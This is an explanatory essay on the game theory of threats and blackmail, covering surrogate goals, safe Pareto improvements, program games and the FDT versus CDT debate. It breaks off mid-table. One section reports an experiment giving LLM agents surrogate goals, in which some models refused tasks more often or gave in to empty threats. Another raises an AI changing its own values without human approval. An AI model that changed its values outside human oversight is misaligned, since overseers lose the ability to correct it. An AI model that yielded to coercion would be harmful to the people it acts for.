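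Samin replied that the "stone" was meant to be a player with fixed behavior and known payoffs. An agent should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody sent, or turned themselves into, because they expected targets to swerve. This holds even if they never thought about this agent in particular. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction for a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9. If somebody designed the robot to do this, a proposer should offer $9 at most about 55% of the time, but nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) adds that an agent that acts like a rock is either as stupid as one or was made by someone smarter, who is the real party to the bargain.

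These replies cover an agent that knows where the boulder came from. An agent that can't tell has to give in with the same probability to both kinds. In the standard game, paying 1/21 of the time is better for the target than always paying only if undeterrable threats make up less than about 10.4% of the threats it would face if it always paid. The limit for a target that always refuses is 10%, so giving in occasionally does almost nothing to solve the boulder problem when the threatener loses little by carrying out a threat. It helps considerably when the threatener would lose a lot, but a threatener who can pass for a boulder may also be able to hide how much it would lose.

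## The view that threats should be redirected to something harmless

An agent that always or sometimes refuses to give in may receive fewer threats, but it still suffers the full harm whenever it refuses and the threatener follows through. A *surrogate goal* is meant to remove that harm by having the agent care about something that doesn't really matter, in the hope that threateners will target that instead. In *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

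### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

Bob can prepare for this by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money. The agent is as likely to give in as before, and carrying out the threat costs her the same $100. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

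In the standard game, if the target's agent pays half the time and the threatener always punishes a refusal, half of the threats end in payment and half in punishment.

| What the threat is aimed at | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something the target cares about | 9.5 | 55 |
| The surrogate goal | 9.5 | 5 |

The remaining loss of 5 comes from paying 10 half the time. An agent that always paid would lose 10 with or without a surrogate goal, so the method helps only if the agent sometimes refuses. It might refuse because it suspects a bluff, because it committed in advance to refusing, or because it chooses at random.

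A surrogate goal can be combined with a known policy of refusing, since the policy reduces the number of threats and the surrogate goal reduces the damage they do. In an earlier example, a target that had bound itself to refuse still received 20 threats and lost 2,000. It would have lost nothing if those threats had been aimed at a surrogate goal. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before trying anything that threateners would resent, so that any punishment for resisting them is harmless.

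### Why the agent has to care equally

If Bob's agent cares less about burned money than about the advertisements, it will give in less often to threats to burn money, and Alice will do better by threatening to run the advertisements. Bob may be tempted to set up his agent this way because burned money doesn't hurt him. If the agent cares more about burned money than about the advertisements, it will give in more often, which makes threatening it more profitable. If it cares about both equally, it avoids both problems, but Alice is then indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the harmful one.

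Bob therefore needs to make the threat to burn money slightly more attractive to Alice than the threat to advertise. His agent could give in a little more often when she threatens to burn money, or a little less often when she threatens to advertise. If Alice knew nothing that Bob didn't, the smallest difference would be enough. But Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that threateners may know more than their targets about the downsides of each threat for themselves. Baumann (2019) gives damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties as examples in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

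Suppose that in the standard game carrying out the harmful threat costs the threatener 1, but carrying out the harmless one costs 3, perhaps because burning money in public looks foolish. If the agent pays half the time in both cases, the threatener averages 9.5 from the harmful threat and 8.5 from the harmless one. The agent can raise the second average to 9.5 by paying about 54% of the time when the threat is harmless. This costs the agent an extra 0.4 per threat, far less than the 50 it saves.

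The target could instead pay only 45% of the time when the threat is harmful. This adds nothing to the target's losses if the threatener switches to the harmless threat, but if the threatener has never heard of surrogate goals and makes the harmful one, the target's average loss rises from 55 to about 59. Under either method, the target has to guess how strongly to tilt the threatener's incentives toward the harmless threat. If the tilt is too small, the harmful threats continue, and if it is too large, the target gives away more than it has to.

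A good surrogate goal therefore stays about as easy to threaten as the real goal when circumstances change. Baumann's original example was a person who fears death threats and comes to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across from existing. Mining technology could make such a sphere much cheaper or more expensive to produce without making murder easier or harder. A better surrogate goal in this respect is to prevent the threatener from burning exactly as much money as the harmful threat would have cost.

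Matching the two threats is harder when several people care about the same thing. A death threat against Alice may pressure her whole family. If each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere pressures only her, so the threatener may still prefer the death threat.

### Making the new goal believable

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes Bob's agent cares whether she does. Bob could pretend that it cares, but if Alice realizes this, she will go back to the advertisements. Even a real surrogate goal has no effect if she doesn't believe in it. Bob is then no worse off than before, provided his agent still responds to harmful threats as it always did.

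People usually infer what someone cares about from what they do. If someone avoids danger, they probably want to stay alive. But a surrogate goal shouldn't affect behavior when there is no threat, because Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money preventing strangers from burning theirs. Observers therefore see little evidence that an agent has a well-designed surrogate goal. The agent could prove that it cares about the goal by wasting some resources on it, or it could let others inspect its workings, which is easier for software than for people. An agent that already has the goal also has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it.

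Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change what they care about in this way, though he mentions anger at the burning of a flag as a possible, debatable example. Yudkowsky noticed a different problem for software. Once an agent really cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about spheres so that nobody can use them in a threat. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. An agent that follows UDT doesn't need to change its goals, because it will treat threats to make spheres as seriously as death threats if that is the best policy.

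### Improvements that are safe for both sides

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, which is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained before. An ordinary Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but it may be hard to tell whether a proposal is one. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who was sure the other would swerve loses by agreeing to toss a coin for who swerves. A safe improvement doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about what would have happened.

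Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to an expert commission. A commission can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both countries raise one. The payoffs are as follows, with the first country's listed first.

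| | Second country demands | Second country yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First country demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| First country yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two governments don't know what their commissions will do, but they can still agree on new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3 to each country, though it is really worth 1. The commissions then face the same table as before, but where they would have gone to war, they now make clashing demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes stay the same. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, for example, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing how often the commissions will make demands, the governments can see that the agreement can't hurt them.

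This reasoning assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or payoff units. A commission would break the second assumption if it became bolder because it knew a clash was now harmless. Each government must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, because a country that disarmed alone would lose heavily.

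A surrogate goal requires only one side to change. Bob alters his agent, and Alice then makes whichever threat suits her better. She loses nothing, and he gains whenever she carries out a threat that would otherwise have harmed him.

Baumann wants to protect the threatener's interests because a threatener who loses out from a target's commitment may punish the target to discourage others from doing the same, and would aim the punishment at something the target really cares about. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar point about people who reject low offers in the ultimatum game. A surrogate goal gives the threatener no such reason to punish the target. It also means Bob doesn't have to work out how strong Alice's position is, as he would if he wanted to offer her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

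Safe improvements aren't available in every game, but side payments make them more common. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede completely, but would never choose to do so unprompted, because it gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing.

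The drivers can agree to write down their moves and let these determine what they actually do and who pays whom. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays them 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. Similar arrangements for the other outcomes can turn every payoff into half its old value plus 2.5. Each driver's payoff from a crash then rises to −2, and nobody does worse in any outcome. Halving a player's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which moves are best, so the drivers should play as they would have before. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe improvements substantially more frequent and larger.

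### Trying it on language models

A surrogate goal works only if the agent responds to harmless threats just as it responds to harmful ones. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can do this. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent spreading the rumors. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

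The researchers usually sampled 20 answers to each threat. They compared how often a model with a surrogate goal gave in to the threat of burning money with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat. They tried four ways of giving a model the goal:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained a model on examples in which it gave in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones.
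- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and respond to the translation.
- The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers had fine-tuned the model that did the translating.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision receives no mention of burning money, so it can't take a harder line on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

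Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the three-step method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The order was the same for every model. The researchers also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A model should behave in these scenarios as it did before it had the surrogate goal.

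| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behavior when there was no threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt | Poor | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned first, more than 10 if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The single prompt also lowered some scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, mostly because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall because it changes other behavior least. The method did not work well with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

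In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as they gave in to real ones. The researchers suspect the models learned this from their training text. Someone in a story who threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread unless they get $100 probably has some reason to think the threat will work.

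A model that never gives in to threats, or always does, would have spoiled the experiment because it already treats both kinds of threat alike. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore empty threats and give in to highly effective ones, and gave examples of each. The main results show how well a model can copy a given way of responding to threats, but they are little evidence of how models respond without such instructions. The models were also several generations old by the time the paper appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and also tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, among others.

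The experiment included no threatener, so it didn't test whether one would switch to the harmless threat. Each scenario also had an obvious harmless equivalent and only two possible responses. If Bob's agent could answer Alice's advertisements with positive ones of its own, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Whether harmless conflict encourages higher demands

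People may bargain harder if they know that a breakdown won't hurt them. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes up this worry in a 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Bob's agent won't bargain harder if it really cares about burned money. But Bob himself might give it tougher instructions from the start, because he knows that a fight won't hurt him. Alice would then get less from threatening to burn money than she used to get from threatening to advertise. If she foresaw this, she would have no reason to go along with the surrogate goal.

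Alice therefore needs some assurance that her cooperation won't make Bob more demanding. This might require that his demands not depend on whether she cooperates, or that they not depend on whether he expects her to. The agenda leaves open which condition is needed.

The order of Bob's decisions may also matter. If he gives his agent the surrogate goal first and then lets it decide how hard to bargain, it will be careful because it doesn't want Alice to burn her money. If he fixes his demands before adding the surrogate goal, he has no such reason for restraint. Surrogate goals may therefore work only for agents that adopt them before any other bargaining commitments. A developer could accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting one, for example by forbidding it to change its values without human approval, if a war then left no humans to give that approval.

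A more basic objection is that an agent able to bind itself to care about burned money could presumably bind itself to refuse all threats instead. In the standard game, a target that everyone knows will refuse loses nothing, while one that pays half the time loses 5 per threat even with a surrogate goal. Oesterheld has acknowledged a gap of this kind in the theory. A safe improvement is better than the parties' default behavior, but not necessarily better than every other option they have.

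The best reply is that refusal doesn't always deter threats, and is harmful when it fails. A surrogate goal also fails if threateners don't know about it, but unlike refusal, it doesn't give them a reason to commit first or to retaliate.

### Choosing between improvements

Two parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. In the desert example, the governments could agree that a clash of unarmed demands gives the whole desert to the first country. Both would still prefer this to war, but the second country would rather share. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, since either one removes the risk of war. However, this gives the other side a reason to propose the version that favors it most.

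*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for two people. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its own person's favorite slot because it expects the other to give way.

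A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining program and a fallback. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate, and works out what would happen if both followed their ordinary programs. If the result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their ordinary programs. Here, both could specify the third slot as the fallback for any clash.

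DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by using some program of this kind, if it is sure others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate. If the other side won't renegotiate or names a different improvement, the outcome stays the same. If the two sides agree on an improvement, both do at least as well as before.

The players still have to name the same improvement. To make this easier, each program can list a set of outcomes it would accept and adjust the list after reading the other's code. Under similar assumptions, each player is then willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee both players a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is its payoff from its least favorite *efficient* outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the scheduling example, the minimum is 1 for each person, which is what they get from the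 other person's favorite slot.

The first assistant can safely accept outcomes that give the other person 1, because the other person could have had that much by conceding completely. If the first assistant also offered 2, the other person's assistant might hold out for 2 and reject outcomes that the first person likes better. Only the minimum can therefore be guaranteed, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with certain beliefs will do no better.

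Applying this result to blackmail raises the worry about higher demands again. Suppose that in the standard game a target committed to refusing meets a threatener committed to punishing, so the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 1. The efficient outcomes are no threat, worth 0 to each, and payment, worth −10 to the target and 20 to the threatener. The guaranteed minimum is therefore −10 for the target and 0 for the threatener. They could reach it if the target destroyed the 10 instead of handing it over.

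This would save the target 90, but the threatener would no longer lose anything when a threat failed. Any chance of payment would then make a threat worthwhile, whereas before the target had to be at least 4.8% likely to pay. A target that foresaw this might do better by refusing to renegotiate with blackmailers. The surrogate goal in the advertising example avoids the problem because Alice has to burn as much money as she would have spent harming Bob. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open how renegotiation would work when one side moves first, as a blackmailer usually does.

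## Whether an act or a policy should be judged

A surrogate goal makes some threats harmless, but an agent facing a harmful one still has to decide whether to pay. Causal and functional decision theorists agree that a target who has received a committed threat will lose less by paying than by refusing, and that people with a reputation for refusing receive fewer threats. They disagree about whether the second fact is a reason to refuse once a threat has arrived.

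### One dollar to avoid ruin

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion. If she blackmails him and he exposes her, everyone learns about the indiscretion and the blackmail, and they both suffer. Donald does better to pay, and Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists have usually taken such cases to show that irrationality can be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude instead that exposing her is rational.

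Schwarz then lowers the blackmailer's price to a single payment of $1, which would save you from ruin. He thinks you would be insane to refuse. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz can't see how that is relevant to someone who has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

He stipulates that the blackmailer predicts people extremely well but sometimes makes mistakes, so even a firm refuser might receive a demand. If the predictor were perfect, a defender of FDT could answer, as one reader did, that the case is impossible because the blackmailer would never have threatened a refuser. He also stipulates that you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone in future. Otherwise, a causal decision theorist might have a reason to refuse too.

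Refusing to pay is the better policy only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and she demands $1, she must threaten fewer than one refuser in a million by mistake. A reader pointed out in 2022 that an FDT agent would pay a less reliable blackmailer. Schwarz agreed, but replied that the agent would still refuse if the blackmailer were reliable enough. He is right, so the example counts against FDT for anyone who shares his intuition that refusing is absurd. But nobody has met a blackmailer this accurate, and refusing may seem absurd partly because people picture an ordinary one, whom an FDT agent would pay.

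Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it sounds odd for an agent holding the letter to take seriously a world without it. They reply that causal agents do something similar, because they do well by imagining that they might act differently, even though in a deterministic world they could only have acted in one way. A causal theorist can answer that an agent doesn't know what it will do until it has decided, but already knows that it has received the letter.

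### Two ways to count the losses

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT agents lose less, but whether this is true depends on which agents one counts.

In Mechanical Blackmail with a 0.09% error rate, the two ways of counting favor opposite policies.

| Who is counted | Average loss of payers | Average loss of refusers |
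| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone | $1,000 | $900 |

Yudkowsky and Soares care about the second row. In an exchange with a reader, Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on this kind of average, but he doesn't think that average is the right test of a decision theory. He would rather compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He adds that he can't prove his test is better.

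A causal theorist looks at what the payment would change for the person making it, so the first row isn't quite the causal standard either. People who received the termite letter lost the same amounts, but a causal theorist still wouldn't pay, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. In Mechanical Blackmail, each refuser who received the letter could have saved $999,000 by paying. A functional theorist compares the two policies across everyone the blackmailer might have threatened.

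William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a more extreme case, called Bomb. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box. If she had expected them to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it.

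An FDT agent takes the left box and burns. As a policy, taking the left box almost always saves $100 and is better than taking the right box unless staying alive is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks the agent's choice breaks a basic rule, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The rule is that someone who is certain what each option will lead to should choose the option with the best result.

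Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, replied beneath the essay that anyone who states a decision problem should also explain how agents come to face it. The bomb is there because of a prediction that would almost always have been different for someone who takes the left box. Demski therefore evaluates policies using the probabilities that held before the prediction. MacAskill had objected that this method fails in ordinary life, because someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that they like hummus better would have to order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy is to order whichever turns out to taste better. This answers the sandwich objection, but it gives MacAskill no reason to accept the same method for Bomb, where following the best policy means dying to save $100.

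### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every situation, since a mind reader could decide to give $1 million only to people who follow EDT. They therefore limit their claim for FDT to what they call *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. A blackmail problem is fair in this sense if the blackmailer threatens anyone who would pay, however they decide, but not if she threatens people for being causal decision theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

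Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives a possible counterexample, Newcomb's Revenge. A person can take a closed box or take both that box and a visible $1,000. A demon has put $1 million in the closed box only if the person would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone sensible takes both boxes here. Those who would also take both in the original problem get $1,001,000, while FDT agents get $1,000.

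Yudkowsky and Soares can call this unfair because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than Newcomb's problem, since in both cases the demon rewards people for a disposition. A reader replied that people constantly reward one another for being trustworthy, whereas demons who punish it are rare. This is a good reply in the case of blackmail, because blackmailers have an obvious motive to look for people who pay, and it is hard to see why anyone would give people $1 million for being willing to pay blackmailers. But the reply only describes what people want and doesn't define fairness.

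Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have no precise definition. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The outcome depends only on how people act, but the FDT agent always loses. They suggest that it should be compared with a causal agent who is punished for acting like a copy of a causal agent, but they don't know how to translate other problems this way.

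Schwarz also thinks that the word "depends" obscures the disagreement. A causal theorist can object that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the closed box, which the agent can't affect. An evidential theorist can count an outcome as depending on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, and EDT will then often do better than FDT. He concludes that there is no independent definition of fairness under which FDT always does best.

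### An evolutionary test

The theories can also be tested in competition, without arguing about which comparison is fair. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations in which agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce and those with lower payoffs more likely to die.

In the first game, agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. Some agents always defected, as causal agents would, and some always cooperated. FDT agents cooperated only if the signal suggested they had met another FDT agent. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents took over the population. When the signal was right only 60% of the time, FDT agents also always defected, so they had no advantage. At about 65%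 accuracy, they eventually took over.

The second game was Newcomb's problem with both boxes open. A predictor put the larger prize in its box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both prizes, would leave the smaller one. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time, agents that would leave the smaller prize earned 9,910 on average, and agents that would take both earned 1,100. FDT agents took over even when the population began with only CDT agents and FDT appeared only by mutation.

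In the third game, agents tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper concedes that the CDT agents in this game reasoned rather shallowly, because they ignored one another when estimating the average.

None of these games includes a threat. The second comes closest, since the agent gives up a guaranteed gain after seeing what the predictor has done. But if the predictor misjudges an FDT agent in that game, the agent still gets the smaller prize, whereas if a blackmailer misjudges an agent that won't give in, the agent suffers the full harm. The simulation also selects agents by their average payoffs, so it can't show whether average payoffs are the right standard.

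A simulation of the standard game might give a less one-sided result. Suppose again that the threatener's forecasts are right 97% of the time. If fewer than about 62% of targets would pay, the threatener does best by sparing those it expects to refuse, so refusers lose less than payers and spread. If more than about 62% would pay, so many of the predicted refusers are payers that the threatener does best by threatening everyone, and payers spread instead. An FDT agent would presumably pay in the second population, and so do no better than a causal agent.

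### Whose policy counts

Schwarz also argues that FDT agents don't always choose the policy that is best for themselves. In his Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would quite possibly never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children.

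Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 40, and never existing 0. Suppose also an 80% chance that he would never have been born if FDT recommended against children. An FDT agent compares 40 for having children with an average of 20 for not having them, so he has children. A causal agent with the same father compares 40 with 100, stays childless and has a much better life.

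Nothing about the son affected his father's decision, so he would have been born even if he had grown up to be a causal decision theorist. This makes the case different from blackmail, where the blackmailer is at least forecasting the target's own behavior. The father matters under FDT only because the same theory guided both decisions.

One reader objected that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on what his father did, and so on back through the generations. If the choices were different, FDT could give father and son different advice. Schwarz replied that the son only has some reason to think the choices were the same. Schwarz also said he would change his own mind if someone showed him how to apply FDT properly. This is hard to show because FDT has no general method for working out what would happen if its recommendations were different.

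MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two agents are using the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and only then. The two calculators are doing the same sum if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different sums if it means what it does here. The foreign calculator is physically identical in both cases, so it seems that what FDT recommends could depend on how somebody chooses to read the symbols.

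This is awkward because defenders of FDT rely heavily on the idea of a shared procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), for example, argues that taking one box in Newcomb's problem must be right if the predictor and the agent are computing the same function. Demski replies to MacAskill that much of the debate doesn't need this idea. If a problem gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, an updateless agent can pick the best policy. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer's error rates are enough for it to do so.

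### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

A causal theorist can accept everything that refusers say about the benefits of being a refuser. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a world in which nobody can lie convincingly. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out their threats, even when doing so harms them greatly, and could enslave anyone who acts only out of self-interest. People can defend themselves by becoming *threat-ignorers*, who ignore all threats even when this makes things worse. Threat-fulfillers don't threaten such people because they can see that it would end badly for both sides.

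Parfit's coconut example is set in this world. He shares a desert island with a threat-fulfiller who uses a bomb to force Parfit to work as his slave. Killing the slave-owner would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. Parfit makes himself a threat-ignorer, which requires him to believe that ignoring threats is always rational, and his slavery ends. Later, the slave-owner briefly forgets that Parfit has changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless Parfit gets him a coconut. Parfit refuses, and the slave-owner carries out the threat, killing them both.

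Parfit calls the change rational but the refusal irrational, as he does in the armed robbery case. Likewise, he argues that the belief he had to acquire can be useful without being true. He illustrates this in his 2001 paper with a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie.

This is a good objection to anyone who argues that FDT must be correct because believing it is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid the objection by saying that rational choice means choosing the output with the best results, whatever anyone believes. They still have to accept that Parfit should keep the coconut if the other man was unlikely enough to make this mistake.

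Parfit adds that the refusal is only an unwelcome side effect of the disposition, since the disposition protects him by being visible, whether or not he acts on it. He says that if a rescue party had just landed, he should try to lose the disposition and hand over the coconut. A functional theorist will reply that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this change. If Parfit would give in whenever refusing became disastrous, he wouldn't have been a threat-ignorer.

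Schwarz suggests that pride could give Donald the same protection, by making refusal the rational choice even under CDT. For a world like ours, he says he would design a causal agent that cares about what happens to others. He thinks this could explain why evolution didn't need to make people follow anything like FDT.

A reader objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy, and makes it impossible to compare decision theories by how well they serve a given set of goals. Changing the goals also doesn't remove the loss from refusing. A proud Donald gets some satisfaction from exposing Stormy, but someone who built a proud agent to manage their money would lose as much from a failed threat as if they had built an FDT agent.

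### FDT as a theory of commitment

MacAskill suggests that FDT and CDT may not be rivals. Philosophers distinguish between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for choosing them. In chess, for example, the winner is whoever delivers checkmate, but players choose moves using rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He thinks CDT is a standard for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best procedure. He prefers what he calls Global CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules each by their own effects. On this view, it may be best to be someone who refuses to pay, although the best act after receiving a threat is to pay.

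Yudkowsky and Soares argue that parents would be delighted to learn that their daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if they had to hide books about the correct theory from her. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow another theory.

One way to reconcile the two sides is to treat FDT as advice about commitments. Both sides agree that it can be worth committing, before a threat arrives, to refuse it. A person could commit today to act in any future situation as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act. They would then refuse Mechanical Blackmail as an FDT agent does, without having to believe that refusing is rational at that point or could change the past.

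This makes refusing easier to understand, but it only works for people who can bind themselves just by deciding to. Schwarz is sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would have this ability, but he insists that an agent who has bound itself to take one box decides nothing when the time comes and blindly carries out its earlier plan. Yudkowsky and Soares instead describe an agent that thinks the matter through after receiving the letter, concludes that it should refuse, and has no wish to switch temporarily to CDT. An agent that had merely committed to refusing might be desperate to get out of the commitment.

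The two readings can also imply different choices. In Retro Blackmail, a commitment made for its effects comes too late to influence the forecast, but an FDT agent refuses anyway. This difference could matter for software, but it hardly matters for people, because nobody has a copy of someone's earlier mind good enough to predict how they would respond to an argument about decision theory.

### What evidence could change

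Much of the practical disagreement depends on facts about threateners. If threateners can't tell refusers from payers, FDT agents will usually pay, as causal agents do. Causal agents will refuse, as FDT agents do, if one refusal deters enough later threats. A simulation that includes threats could show which policy loses less in a given population. Working out what would follow if FDT gave different advice could settle whether Schwarz is right about Procreation.

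Schwarz stipulates all the relevant facts in the $1 case, so better evidence wouldn't settle it. The blackmailer has made a rare mistake, the target knows it, and there will be no more threats. Both sides agree that paying costs $1, that refusing means ruin, and that refusing would have been the better policy to have beforehand. Settling the case requires choosing whether to judge the target by what it can still change or by how well its way of choosing does across all the situations it might have faced.

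The choice between judging acts and judging policies matters less to someone setting rules for others. A company that asked a causal theorist and a functional theorist to write its policy on ransom demands could get the same answer from both, as long as threateners would see the policy and staff could not break it. The theorists would disagree about what an employee should do if a demand arrived anyway and the employee found they were free to pay.

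## Whether the threatener or the target commits first

A company's policy of refusing ransom demands protects it only if threateners see the policy before they commit to carrying out their threats. But if a target can commit to refusing no matter what the threatener does, a threatener can also commit to punishing refusal no matter what the target has committed to. It isn't obvious which of them should give way.

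Imagine a town where nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. The new mayor has dark secrets, and several people plan to blackmail her. On her first day in office, she livestreams a hypnotist making her unable to give in. The blackmailers watch it and drop their plans, and later mayors copy her. Then a crime boss who knows the next mayor's secrets sends him a video on election night. It shows the boss being hypnotized to expose the mayor unless he pays, even if the mayor has been hypnotized too.

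With the payoffs of the standard game, if the mayor still visits the hypnotist the next morning, he will lose 100 and the boss will lose 1. If he stays at home and pays, he will lose only 10, so he pays. He should have seen the hypnotist during the campaign, but a boss who expected that would have seen the hypnotist before the campaign began. Parfit noticed the same problem in his desert island case, where Parfit can end his slavery by making himself ignore threats only because the slave-owner has foolishly not threatened to disregard such a change.

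### The Countess and the Baron

*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a model of this problem that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and wants money from her to keep quiet. Exposure would hurt him as much as her. The Baron's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
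| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The Baron acts after the Countess, so he can choose from four tactics, each of which sets his response to each of her choices.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
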